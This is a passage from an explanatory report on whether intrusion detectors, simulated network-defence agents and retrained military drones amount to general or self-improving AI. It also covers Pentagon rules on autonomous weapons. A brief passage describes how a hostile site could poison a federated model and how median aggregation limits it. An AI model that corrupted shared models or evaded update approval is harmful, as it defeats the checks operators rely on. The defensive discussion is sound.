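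The detector classifies the first two correctly. It then raises an alarm about the technician, whose test is unusual but harmless, and misses the intruder, whose traffic keeps the usual proportion of packets to bytes. A real autoencoder has more features and might catch the second copy by some other sign, but its score would still measure how badly the network rebuilt the traffic. The detector has no information about whether anyone meant harm.

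Kitsune divides its 115 features into small groups that tend to vary together and gives each group its own autoencoder. A final autoencoder takes the errors of the others and produces the overall score, so it can detect when two errors that normally rise together no longer do. Kitsune uses the root mean squared error, √(s(x)/n), instead of the squared distance, s(x). Because n is fixed for a given autoencoder, both measures rank traffic in the same order from least to most unusual.

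One simple way to set the threshold is to multiply the highest score from training by a sensitivity setting that the user chooses. In the tests, Kitsune trained on the first million packets, which took between 8 and 52 minutes to arrive, and the model was then frozen. Mirsky and colleagues call Kitsune an "online" detector because it handles one packet at a time and then discards it. The term doesn't mean that Kitsune keeps learning indefinitely, though some other detectors do keep updating in use. Training also assumes that the traffic is clean, so Kitsune may learn to treat the activity of an intruder who is already on the network as normal.

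The system outputs a number for each packet and, when the number is too high, logs the packet's details. The log entry doesn't include the attack's name, an explanation of it or a proposed response.

Kitsune did well despite this limited output. Mirsky and colleagues tested it on nine attacks, eight on a network of surveillance cameras. For the ninth, they infected a security camera on a busier Wi-Fi network with the Mirai malware. Kitsune performed comparably to detectors that could go through the whole dataset many times. In one test, they spliced a small computer into a network cable to intercept the traffic, and Kitsune detected this better than a standard statistical method did. It had no example of a wiretap to learn from and relied on changes in statistics such as packet timing, which failing equipment could also cause.

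### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right about nearly every event and still be wrong in nearly every alarm it raises, because attacks are rare. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records are malicious. Suppose the detector flags 99% of malicious records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (Axelsson uses this pair of percentages for a medical test that illustrates the same problem.)

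The detector then raises 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,980, or about 10,000, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

P(intrusion | alarm) = 19.8 / (19.8 + 9,999.8) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, a single day's alarms would take more than 800 hours.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

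The share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, P(A | not I), because the formula multiplies it by the very large number of harmless records. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add 0.2 true alarms per day, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones. Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm system long before 99.8% of its alarms are false, and he thought that even 50% might be too many.

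The calculation somewhat overstates the problem because it treats every record as a separate event. Software can bundle related alarms into one, and an intrusion that touches ten records gives the detector ten chances to catch it. False alarms are still a problem, though. Mirsky and colleagues measured Kitsune's detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which they describe as very low. In one of their camera datasets, a million packets took about 33 minutes. That is about 43 million packets a day and, at 0.1%, about 43,000 false positives. They also counted how many malicious packets Kitsune could catch with no false positives at all, which is a harder test and probably closer to what an analyst wants.

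Rare attacks would cause the same trouble for a human analyst who had only the 115 numbers to go on, so the base-rate problem is weak evidence that a detector lacks general intelligence. The difference between the two is that the analyst can then call the technician and ask whether he is running a test.

### Moving a detector to another network

Cross-dataset studies provide better evidence about generality. Researchers train a detector on traffic from one network and test it, without retraining, on traffic from another. The task is still to tell attacks from harmless traffic, so these studies test how well the detector handles distribution shift, which is much less demanding than transfer to a new task.

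In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small classifiers for industrial networks on the Edge-IIoTset dataset and tested them on two others. Gotham 2025 contains traffic from 104 connected devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from an industrial control testbed. The classifiers used the same 16 simple features on all three datasets.

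The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that set off an alarm). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a detector scores well only if both are high. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the score of a device that raises an alarm for everything, calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset.

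| Detector | Edge-IIoTset (home) | Gotham 2025 | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Alarm for everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On the WUSTL data, all four classifiers did slightly worse than the device that always raises an alarm. The decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks, but only 7.2% of its alarms were for real attacks. Since attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, it must have raised an alarm for about 99% of the traffic.

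The lower share of malicious traffic accounts for little of the drop from the home score. Half of the traffic in the home test was malicious, and precision falls when attacks are rarer. But if the decision tree had kept its home error rates with only 7.3% malicious traffic, its F1 score would still have been about 0.93.

Hakim and colleagues traced the failure to what the classifiers had learned. Network traffic often carries port numbers, which indicate the service it is meant for, such as web pages or email. Earlier work had shown that classifiers could score well on a popular dataset by using the destination port alone, because particular attacks happened to go to particular ports. The team therefore replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories, one of which was "none", but the classifiers relied on the categories instead. The strongest sign of an attack that the decision tree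 had learned was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the home dataset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

This test was demanding in some respects, because the classifiers had only sixteen coarse features to use and the WUSTL data lacked four of them, which the team filled with zeros. A human expert with only those numbers might not do well either. But the same features were enough for the classifiers to score 0.97 on data from the same source as their training data, so they had learned patterns that worked on that data but were not reliable signs of attack in general.

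A small amount of labelled data from the new network helped some of the classifiers. The decision tree's score on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after the team retrained it with 14,805 extra examples, though smaller samples had made no difference. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 examples but got worse with more. The convolutional network never improved. In each case, people had to supply and label the examples.

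*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with two other datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. The best model when tested on the same dataset it was trained on was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. After training on UNSW-NB15, it classified 95.1% of that dataset correctly, but only 38.1% of TON_IoT. When it was trained on TON_IoT instead, accuracy fell from 99.8% on that dataset to 39.5% on UNSW-NB15. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of changing networks, because the models could use all the available features when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but only the seven features shared by both datasets when tested on the other.

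One of their models, a logistic regression (a simple formula that weighs up the features), was trained on UNSW-NB15 and classified 77.8% of TON_IoT records correctly. But its precision and recall imply that it labelled more than 99% of the records in that test as attacks, when about 78% were. Hakim and colleagues' decision tree behaved in much the same way on the WUSTL data, where attacks were rare, and its accuracy was 7.8%. Neither model did much to tell attacks from harmless traffic, and their accuracy scores differ so much mainly because the tests contained different proportions of attacks.

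Hakim and colleagues summarise older studies with similar results. Cantone and colleagues (2024) found that four classifiers went from near-perfect scores to roughly chance level on other datasets, and Verkerken and colleagues (2022) found a substantial drop for detectors trained without labels. So the problem extends beyond classifiers, although it matters less for an anomaly detector like Kitsune, which users are supposed to train afresh on each network.

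Some researchers use "cross-dataset generalization" for a weaker result. *From Detection to Response* (2026) applies the term to a detector that scored 99.84% on one dataset and 95.30% on another, with adjustments for each. The same design apparently worked after separate training on each dataset. This is useful for building a detector, but the ability to handle both datasets comes from the design and the people who retrain it, not from any one trained model.

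### Finding attacks that nobody has seen before

The strongest case for calling a detector intelligent is that it might catch an attack no human has described. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), probably the best-known critique in the field, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson questioned how far machine learning could do this, arguing that it is better at finding things similar to past examples than things unlike them.

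A spam filter learns from millions of unwanted messages and millions of wanted ones, and only has to decide which group a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector learns from harmless activity alone and must treat anything else as a possible attack. This works only if the training data cover nearly all the harmless activity that could occur, which they never do on a large network, because people install new programs, move offices and start large backups at odd hours. Sommer and Paxson concluded that learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks than truly new ones.

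They had other reasons for doubt. *Mind the Gap* (2020), a later study of the distance between machine learning research and security practice, lists six challenges from their paper. Besides similarity, these are the serious harm errors can do, the gap between a detector's result and what it means to the people running the network, the great variety of normal traffic, the difficulty of sound evaluation, and adversaries who try to avoid detection. A bad book recommendation costs a shop very little, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do far more damage.

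Kitsune detected attacks without training on examples of them, so learning what is normal can work. But most of its tests took place on a network of eight cameras that did little except send video. Mirsky and colleagues say that assuming clean, normal training data is practical in such networks. Their success is consistent with Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the detector's job narrow and to understand the threat before choosing a method.

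*ML Defender* also presents its Suricata comparison as support for Sommer and Paxson, on the grounds that signatures require prior knowledge of a threat and learned detection does not. Signatures do require that knowledge, but the rest is nearly the reverse of what Sommer and Paxson argued. They accepted that an anomaly detector could react to something new, but doubted whether it could do so without also reacting to all the harmless new things that happen on a network every day.

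The evidence since 2010 has mostly supported them. *Mind the Gap* notes that malware detectors have also missed far more outside the laboratory, partly because the proportion of malware was different. The cross-dataset results show that even supervised classifiers, which have the easier job of matching past examples, can rely on patterns peculiar to one dataset. A learned detector may still be able to find new attacks on a varied network, but a high score on a single dataset is poor evidence that it will.

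Kitsune can flag an unfamiliar attack without working out how the attack operates. It calculates the rebuilding error and flags the traffic if the error is large, just as it does when a cable is faulty.

### Agents that defend simulated networks

Some researchers have gone beyond raising alarms and built agents that learn to respond to attacks. They use reinforcement learning, the same method that produced the simulated fighter pilots, and they usually train the agents in simulators, because an untrained agent makes thousands of mistakes that no real network could afford. (How much a detector on a real network may do by itself depends on what its owner permits.)

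The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, public contests that began in 2021 under a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the second challenge, the network had 13 computers in three zones, and the attacker started with access to one of the least important computers. The defending agent and the attacker each took one action per turn.

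The agent based each choice only on its state, a summary of the network made up of 52 zeros and ones. Each computer had four of these digits, which recorded whether there had been suspicious activity on it and how far the attacker seemed to have got. The agent could inspect a computer, remove malicious software, restore the computer from a clean copy, or set up a decoy service to waste the attacker's time.

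The reward consisted entirely of penalties. The agent lost 0.1 points for each turn that the attacker fully controlled an ordinary office computer, and 1 point for each turn on an important server. It also lost 1 point for restoring any machine, because the machine's users would lose service, and 10 points for an attack that disrupted the main operational server. Leaving aside the risk that the attacker spreads, restoring an office computer reduces the total penalty only if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than ten turns. For an important server, the threshold is one turn. The agent learns to protect the servers first because the people who wrote the penalties decided that servers mattered more.

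Reinforcement learning did well in these contests. Cardiff University's winning entry in the second challenge used the opening moves to identify which known attacker it was facing, then switched to responses trained for that attacker. This clever solution depends on the entry facing an attacker it has trained against.

A different network causes a more basic problem, because each of the 52 inputs belongs to a particular computer. An agent of this design has nowhere to put information about a fourteenth computer. If someone swapped the positions of a server and an office computer in the list, the agent would protect the wrong machine until it was retrained. The third challenge used a simulated swarm of drones whose communications were under attack. Its inputs and actions were different, so an agent from the second challenge could not be entered without changes. To make an agent work better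 across networks of different sizes, researchers have to redesign its inputs.

Agents can adapt to a changed opponent if they get more training. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, tested this in Cyberwheel, a simulator built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They trained an attacking agent with no defender present, then trained a defending agent against it, then retrained the attacker against that defender, and so on. Each agent's performance recovered when its turn to train came. The experiment shows that training the agents against each other can improve both, but each adapted by retraining after the researchers had updated its opponent. They did not report how a trained defender performed against an attacker or on a network it had never encountered.

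Oesch's group at the same laboratory recommends limiting each agent to a single stage of defence, such as detection or recovery, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), which deals mainly with agents built on language models. An agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train, and dividing the work this way matches how security teams already operate. An organisation that followed this advice would get broad protection by connecting many narrow agents, much as Scaleout's engineers combined small calculations into a complete mission.

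## What these systems learn, when they learn it, and what keeps the learning within bounds

Drones and intrusion detectors do most of their learning before deployment, when developers train a model on collected examples. Developers can also retrain the model between missions or software releases and install the new version. In online learning, the software updates the model's parameters during use. People who call a machine "adaptive" often have online learning in mind, but it is rare in combat drones.

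Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* covers a partnership between Scaleout, which wrote the Swedish drone's software, and the French company AI Verse. AI Verse generates realistic, labelled images of battlefields so that developers can train a detector before they have enough real footage. Scaleout's system then retrains the detector at sites in the field. Neither step requires a drone to learn while it is fighting, so the headline can mislead readers about when the learning happens.

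### What one step of learning changes

Neural networks learn by repeating one small calculation, whether in a laboratory or in the field:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of parameters, t counts the steps, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model did on some examples. The gradient, ∇L, gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If the gradient for one parameter is 4 and η is 0.01, that parameter falls by 0.04. Training the drone's small object detector repeats this update many thousands of times, adjusting about three million parameters at each step.

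Training changes only the model's parameters. People have already fixed the loss, the inputs, the type of model and its possible actions or outputs. Decision trees learn by a different procedure, but people fix the same things for them. An object detector's loss penalises misplaced boxes and wrong labels. A detector with outputs for three types of vehicle will not learn to report whether a vehicle is abandoned, however long it trains, because it has no output for that and the loss doesn't reward it.

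However, a fixed loss does not by itself make a system narrow. Developers also train large language models with a fixed loss, which at first mostly measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, and those models have learned many unrelated tasks. Text can describe almost any task, so training a model to predict it rewards a far wider range of abilities than training one to draw boxes around three types of vehicle.

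### A baseline that follows the traffic

Online learning can be very simple. Suppose an intrusion detector counts the connections on a network each minute. Its baseline, b, is 100 connections a minute, and it raises an alarm when the count is more than 30 above the baseline. At each step, it moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the current count, x:

b(t+1) = b(t) + 0.1 × (x(t) − b(t))

This is the same update rule with a single parameter. If the loss is half the squared gap between baseline and count, ½(b − x)², the gradient is b − x, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives this formula.

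The company then opens a second office, and traffic rises lawfully to 120 connections a minute.

| Step | Baseline | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 |
| 1 | 102 | 132 |
| 2 | 103.8 | 133.8 |
| 5 | 108.2 | 138.2 |
| 10 | 113.0 | 143.0 |

After ten steps the baseline is 113 and the alarm limit is 143. A busy minute with 135 connections no longer sets off a false alarm, as it would have before. But the detector has no information about why traffic rose, so it would adapt to a slow hostile change too.

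Engineers have to choose how fast the baseline moves. A larger step would adapt to the new office sooner, but it would also let a few unusual minutes shift the baseline too far. A frozen baseline avoids that problem but causes false alarms after legitimate changes. If traffic settled permanently at 140, a detector with a frozen baseline of 100 would raise an alarm every minute until someone reset it.

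### Which systems learn while in use

Many of the detectors described so far run frozen models. Kitsune, the detector built from autoencoders, stopped learning after its first million packets. Its running totals of recent traffic keep changing, but they are inputs to the model, and the same totals would produce the same score a year later. Similarly, the drone's record of where it last detected a target affects what it does next but not how it recognises things.

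The classifiers in the cross-dataset studies also stayed fixed unless researchers retrained them. Signature-based programs change when people supply new rules. Detectors with moving baselines do learn in use, as do some anomaly detectors with more complicated models. Security companies don't always disclose which parts of their products keep updating, so it is hard to tell how common learning in use is.

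Lazer and colleagues give a scale of autonomy on which continuous learning appears only at the top level, in systems that also plan and act on open-ended problems. The moving baseline doesn't fit that scale, because it learns continuously with one line of arithmetic and does no planning. In real security work, its role is closer to what they call classical monitoring, which checks activity against fixed thresholds and rules. Continuous learning may come with advanced abilities in some systems, but it doesn't require them.

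Scaleout's accounts of its drones conflict. The company claims in its brochure *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026) that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning" and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. But Hellander, its chief executive, said in a TechRadar interview, *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, that small drones typically run a finished model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on a computer on the ground. Onboard learning exists in research, he added, but "uncontrolled mid-mission retraining creates serious assurance problems."

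Hellander's account is more credible, partly because he had a commercial reason to claim more. Ultralytics (2026), which publishes the drone's object detector, also describes retraining at ground stations and explains that retraining takes far more computing power than running a finished model. The brochure may describe what the platform allows, since its software kit supports training on Nvidia Jetson computers, the same family as the Swedish drone's computer.

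Ukrainian developers also retrain small onboard models as conditions change. According to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, companies get their training data from their own battlefield operations or from social media. Military authorities can also select data from a larger collection and let companies train on them in a protected environment. People therefore do much of the adapting that makes these drones more useful from month to month.

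Target-following software may be a small exception. Some visual trackers keep a template of the object they are following and update it as the object turns, often with a running average much like the moving baseline. A drone with such a tracker would be learning in flight, but the template would be useful only for following that object, and the drone would usually discard it when the flight ended.

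### Retraining across a network of ground stations

Scaleout retrains its detectors by federated learning, in which several sites train copies of a model on their own data and share the resulting parameters instead of the data. *Adaptive Federated Learning in Resource Constrained Edge Computing Systems*, a paper from the US-British military research programme DAIS, explains that armies want this because coalition partners are reluctant to share confidential data and battlefield networks can carry only limited traffic.

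The cycle begins when drones bring footage to a ground station with its own graphics processors. Software selects the frames most likely to be useful, an operator labels them, and the station trains the existing model on them for a few more passes. The station sends the updated model to a central program, which combines it with versions from other sites and sends the result back. The model Scaleout uses most is about 10.7 megabytes, according to Ultralytics, while the footage can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

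The standard way to combine the versions is federated averaging, which gives more weight to sites with more data:

θ = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + ... + nₖθₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + ... + nₖ)

Each θ on the right is one site's parameters, and each n is the number of examples that site trained on. Suppose one site trained on 300 pictures and ended with 0.50 for some parameter, while another trained on 100 pictures and ended with 0.70. The combined value is (300 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.70) / 400 = 0.55.

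In Scaleout's example, a battalion encounters a new kind of camouflage. After the next training cycle, every other unit's detector should recognise it better, even though those units have no pictures of it. However, averaging can dilute a pattern that matters at only one site.

TecnoAndroid quotes Hellander as saying that releasing several new versions within a day would give an army a lasting advantage. Ultralytics says an update takes hours instead of weeks, but it published that figure to promote its own models. A fast update is not necessarily an improvement, and neither Hellander nor Ultralytics gives detection rates from before and after an update.

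Scaleout developed the network in a project called FEDAIR under DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology. Oracle, whose hardware the project used, reports that local command centres kept combining updates while cut off from central command.

In 2026 Scaleout demonstrated a related setup for the Swedish Air Force. Tom's Hardware describes two ground stations, ALPHA at an air base and BRAVO in a laboratory in Uppsala. ALPHA kept a stable link, while the testers degraded BRAVO's connection and then cut it. BRAVO kept analysing video at full speed and stored its detections. When the link returned, BRAVO sent the backlog in order of priority, starting with a signal that it was still working, followed by critical alerts, signs that conditions had drifted from the training data, model updates, and routine measurements.

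BRAVO also continued "active learning" while offline. Hellander uses the term for choosing which frames a person should label, not for a machine retraining itself. The chosen frames might show unfamiliar objects or contain detections with low confidence. A frame with a truck detected at 0.51 confidence is a better candidate than one at 0.98, because a label is more likely to correct a mistake. However, choosing frames by confidence tends to miss confident mistakes like those of the US Air Force's target-recognition program.

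The demonstration showed that a ground station can keep working without its link and catch up afterwards. It is weak evidence about learning in combat because it did not test whether the detector improved, and the disconnected station was in a laboratory.

### Checks on an update

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces. Hellander told TechRadar that Scaleout tests each candidate against a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The candidate can then run in shadow mode, analysing the same video as the current model without affecting what the system does. An operator then decides whether to approve it. A ground station or drone that loses its link keeps using the last approved model.

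Each check can miss something. Suppose retraining on winter pictures raises a detector's success rate in snow from 70% to 85% but lowers its rate in summer from 90% to 80%. If half of the benchmark pictures show snow, the overall score rises from 80% to 82.5%, and the loss in summer goes unnoticed unless someone looks at the two seasons separately. Shadow mode shows where two models disagree, but someone still has to find out which is right. The operators are rarely machine learning engineers, as Ultralytics points out, so they may have little besides the benchmark score to judge a model by.

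If a faulty model gets through anyway, operators need to be able to roll back to an earlier version, although this cannot undo a strike that has already happened. Scaleout keeps a registry of model versions and records how each one was made. Such records should let operators work out which drones ran a faulty model.

Scaleout also advertises that updated models can go out to whole swarms "without manual intervention". This is compatible with Hellander's account if an operator approves a model once and software then distributes it. If the phrase means that no one approves the model at all, one bad update could reach every drone before anyone noticed. (US defence policy separately calls for new tests when changes to an autonomous weapon's software could affect how it behaves.)

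Federated learning adds the risk that a faulty or hostile site will corrupt the shared model. Suppose five sites with equal amounts of data report 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 5.00 for the same parameter. The average is 1.40, far from four of the five values, while the median, or middle value, is 0.51. Using the median limits the damage from one extreme value, but it can also discard a site that differs for a good reason, such as being the only one with snow. Engineers evidently don't regard the problem as solved, because IEEE AESS, a society of aerospace engineers, was still inviting teams in May 2026 to develop ways of validating updates across drone systems and withstanding malicious ones (IEEE AESS, 2026).

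Operators of intrusion detectors can use similar checks, such as limiting how far a baseline may move in a day without an analyst's approval or comparing it every month with an old copy.

Removing these checks would not make such systems more general. If Scaleout dropped the operator's approval, faulty updates would reach the drones sooner, but the detector would still take in pictures and put out labelled boxes, and the range of tasks it could learn would stay the same.

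### From changing parameters to redesigning the learning

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the process that makes it capable, so that each improvement helps produce the next. This would require more than learning from new data. A rough scale shows how far these systems are from doing this.

| Kind of change | What changes | How far drones and detectors get |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter update | The numbers in an existing model | Moving baselines do this alone, during use |
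| Retraining | The whole model, through a new round of training | Scaleout's drones and many detectors, with people supplying labels or approval |
| Automated model search | The type or structure of the model | Developers can use it before release; the deployed system doesn't run it |
| Redesign of the learning process | The loss, the training method or the way of gathering data | None of the systems described here |

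An automated model search builds many candidate models, trains each one and keeps the best. Kitsune's setup is slightly similar, since the network's traffic determines how many autoencoders it builds. But Kitsune sets its structure once, by a rule its designers wrote, and never tests whether another structure would work better.

Scaleout's training cycle is weakly recursive. The detector helps choose the frames for its own retraining, so a better detector might choose better frames and improve further. This is probably the best argument for calling the system self-improving. However, the detector only gets better at recognising vehicles, which helps with choosing frames but not with designing loss functions or training methods. The loop also needs a person to label the frames in every cycle.

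### A numerical test for self-improving AI

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a numerical threshold that makes it possible to test the claim. His scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, with "Self-Improving AI" at level 2. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on up to ten properties, including autonomy, generality, planning, use of tools and self-revision, and combines the scores into an index, C, by a weighted geometric mean:

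C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × ... × xₙ^wₙ)^(1/W)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a zero on any property that counts makes the index zero.

Chojecki then defines a self-improvement coefficient, κ = dC/dR, where R is the total cost of the resources used. It measures how much the index rises for each extra unit of resources, and he intends it to capture growth driven by the system itself. To reach level 2, a system must keep κ above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must also have a self-revision score above zero, with an auditable record, and keep at least 80% of its original index through seven days of changing conditions without human patches. Other properties also have minimum scores, such as 0.3 for generality and 0.5 for planning.

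Scaleout's detector fails because Chojecki counts a change as self-revision only if the system makes it without human labels. An operator labels the pictures, so the detector scores zero for self-revision. Its index is therefore zero, and κ stays at zero no matter how much better the detector gets at finding vehicles.

The case for the moving baseline is stronger, because it updates itself without labels. Chojecki measures a revision by comparing the revised system with a frozen copy. In his example, the revised system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the revision gets credit for only 0.04. He then multiplies this by 0.9 because the system did most but not all of the work itself. The detector with the moving baseline could also beat a frozen copy, since it would raise fewer false alarms after the second office opened. But it uses no tools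 and makes no plans, so its index would still be zero.

A more generous test would leave out the index and measure only whether the detector keeps improving at its one task. Suppose it updates once an hour. The gap between its baseline and the new level of traffic starts at 20 connections, falls to 7 after ten hours and is about 0.1 after two days. The detector then has almost nothing left to improve for the other five days of the week. If traffic changed again, it would mostly regain accuracy it had just lost. It might well meet the requirement to keep 80% of its performance for a week, because a moving baseline helps maintain performance as traffic changes.

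The threshold is open to dispute. One author proposed it and chose the default values, and a system that improved itself extremely well alone would still fail if it scored zero for coordination with other agents. So the zeros in the index are fairly weak evidence. The levelling off is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how anyone weights the scores.

Chojecki also measures whether improvement speeds up or slows down, using the second derivative d²C/dR². A positive value means that each unit of resources brings a bigger gain than the last, as one would expect if improvements helped produce further improvements. The moving baseline's gains shrink instead. It closes the gap by 2 connections in the first step, 1.8 in the second and 1.62 in the third.

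### AI systems that work on AI research

Large language models, by contrast, now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role.

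OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

None of these figures shows a loop that keeps going without people, and some evidence points against one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in September 2026 that the best models' scores on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since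 September 2024. Its earlier estimate, from data up to the end of 2025, was about 15. A strong self-sustaining loop should make that rate climb, although the effect could take time to appear.

An AI model that writes code could write a better training program for a drone's object detector. The detector would then find more vehicles, but it would not have helped write the program and would be no more able to write the next one.

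## What the systems are permitted to decide, and what permission shows about intelligence

Training largely determines what a drone or an intrusion detector can do. Its owners then decide how much of that it may do without human approval. The rules that armies and companies use to grant this permission mostly concern things other than intelligence, even though news that a drone "may attack by itself" can sound like a description of how intelligent it is.

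### The American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers armed drones but not intrusion detectors, because it excludes "cyberspace capabilities". It classifies weapons by who or what selects the target, where selecting means identifying the individual target or particular group of targets to attack.

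A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them, time the shot and steer the weapon in the last seconds. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general type of target doesn't count as one. If an operator tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is selecting the target.

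An autonomous weapon does not need an operator to select its targets. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means that an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the weapon does not need the operator's approval to attack. By these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, while the Swedish test drone, which chose its own target as a pilot stood by, would probably count as operator-supervised.

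The boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected the formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it.

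All these weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The rule does not require a person to approve each attack or control the weapon constantly. A commander can also exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what it may attack.

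That judgement includes limits on time and area. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone with a jammed radio link can't get that input, so it would have to break off the attack.

These limits also restrict how many unexpected things a drone can meet. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and scans a strip 200 metres wide covers 14.4 square kilometres in an hour. If the commander allows it only ten minutes, it covers 2.4 square kilometres, which someone could check for schools and farms before the launch.

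### Review before use and testing after changes

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers also review the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

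Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles or other objects when an attack is too sudden or too large for people to handle.

A weapon that has passed its initial operational tests needs more tests if it changes. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded" and to look for new operating states. The directive covers "any further changes to the system", which seems to include retraining a detector, although it does not mention machine learning. A change that takes a weapon outside its original approval, such as a substantially different set of targets, also requires a new senior review. Retraining a drone on winter pictures of the same vehicles would therefore probably require new tests, and adding patrol boats to its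 targets might also require a new senior review.

Under these rules, a drone that kept learning in flight would be difficult to approve because it would no longer be the version that people had tested. The directive does require some adaptability, but under human control. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon on new data and correct any unintended behaviour.

The review does not measure how many kinds of task a weapon can do. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, favour narrow systems because they require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses. A seeker that recognises a dozen radars is fairly easy to describe and test, while a machine that could do almost anything would be much harder to test. Its breadth might therefore make approval less likely.

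Actual practice may be looser than the written rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines came from a 2021 memo, not the directive. But the directive also requires monitoring, so the answers are reason for some caution about how closely projects follow it.

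The rules may soon change. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November 2026, and what the update will change is not publicly clear.

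### What states agreed in Geneva

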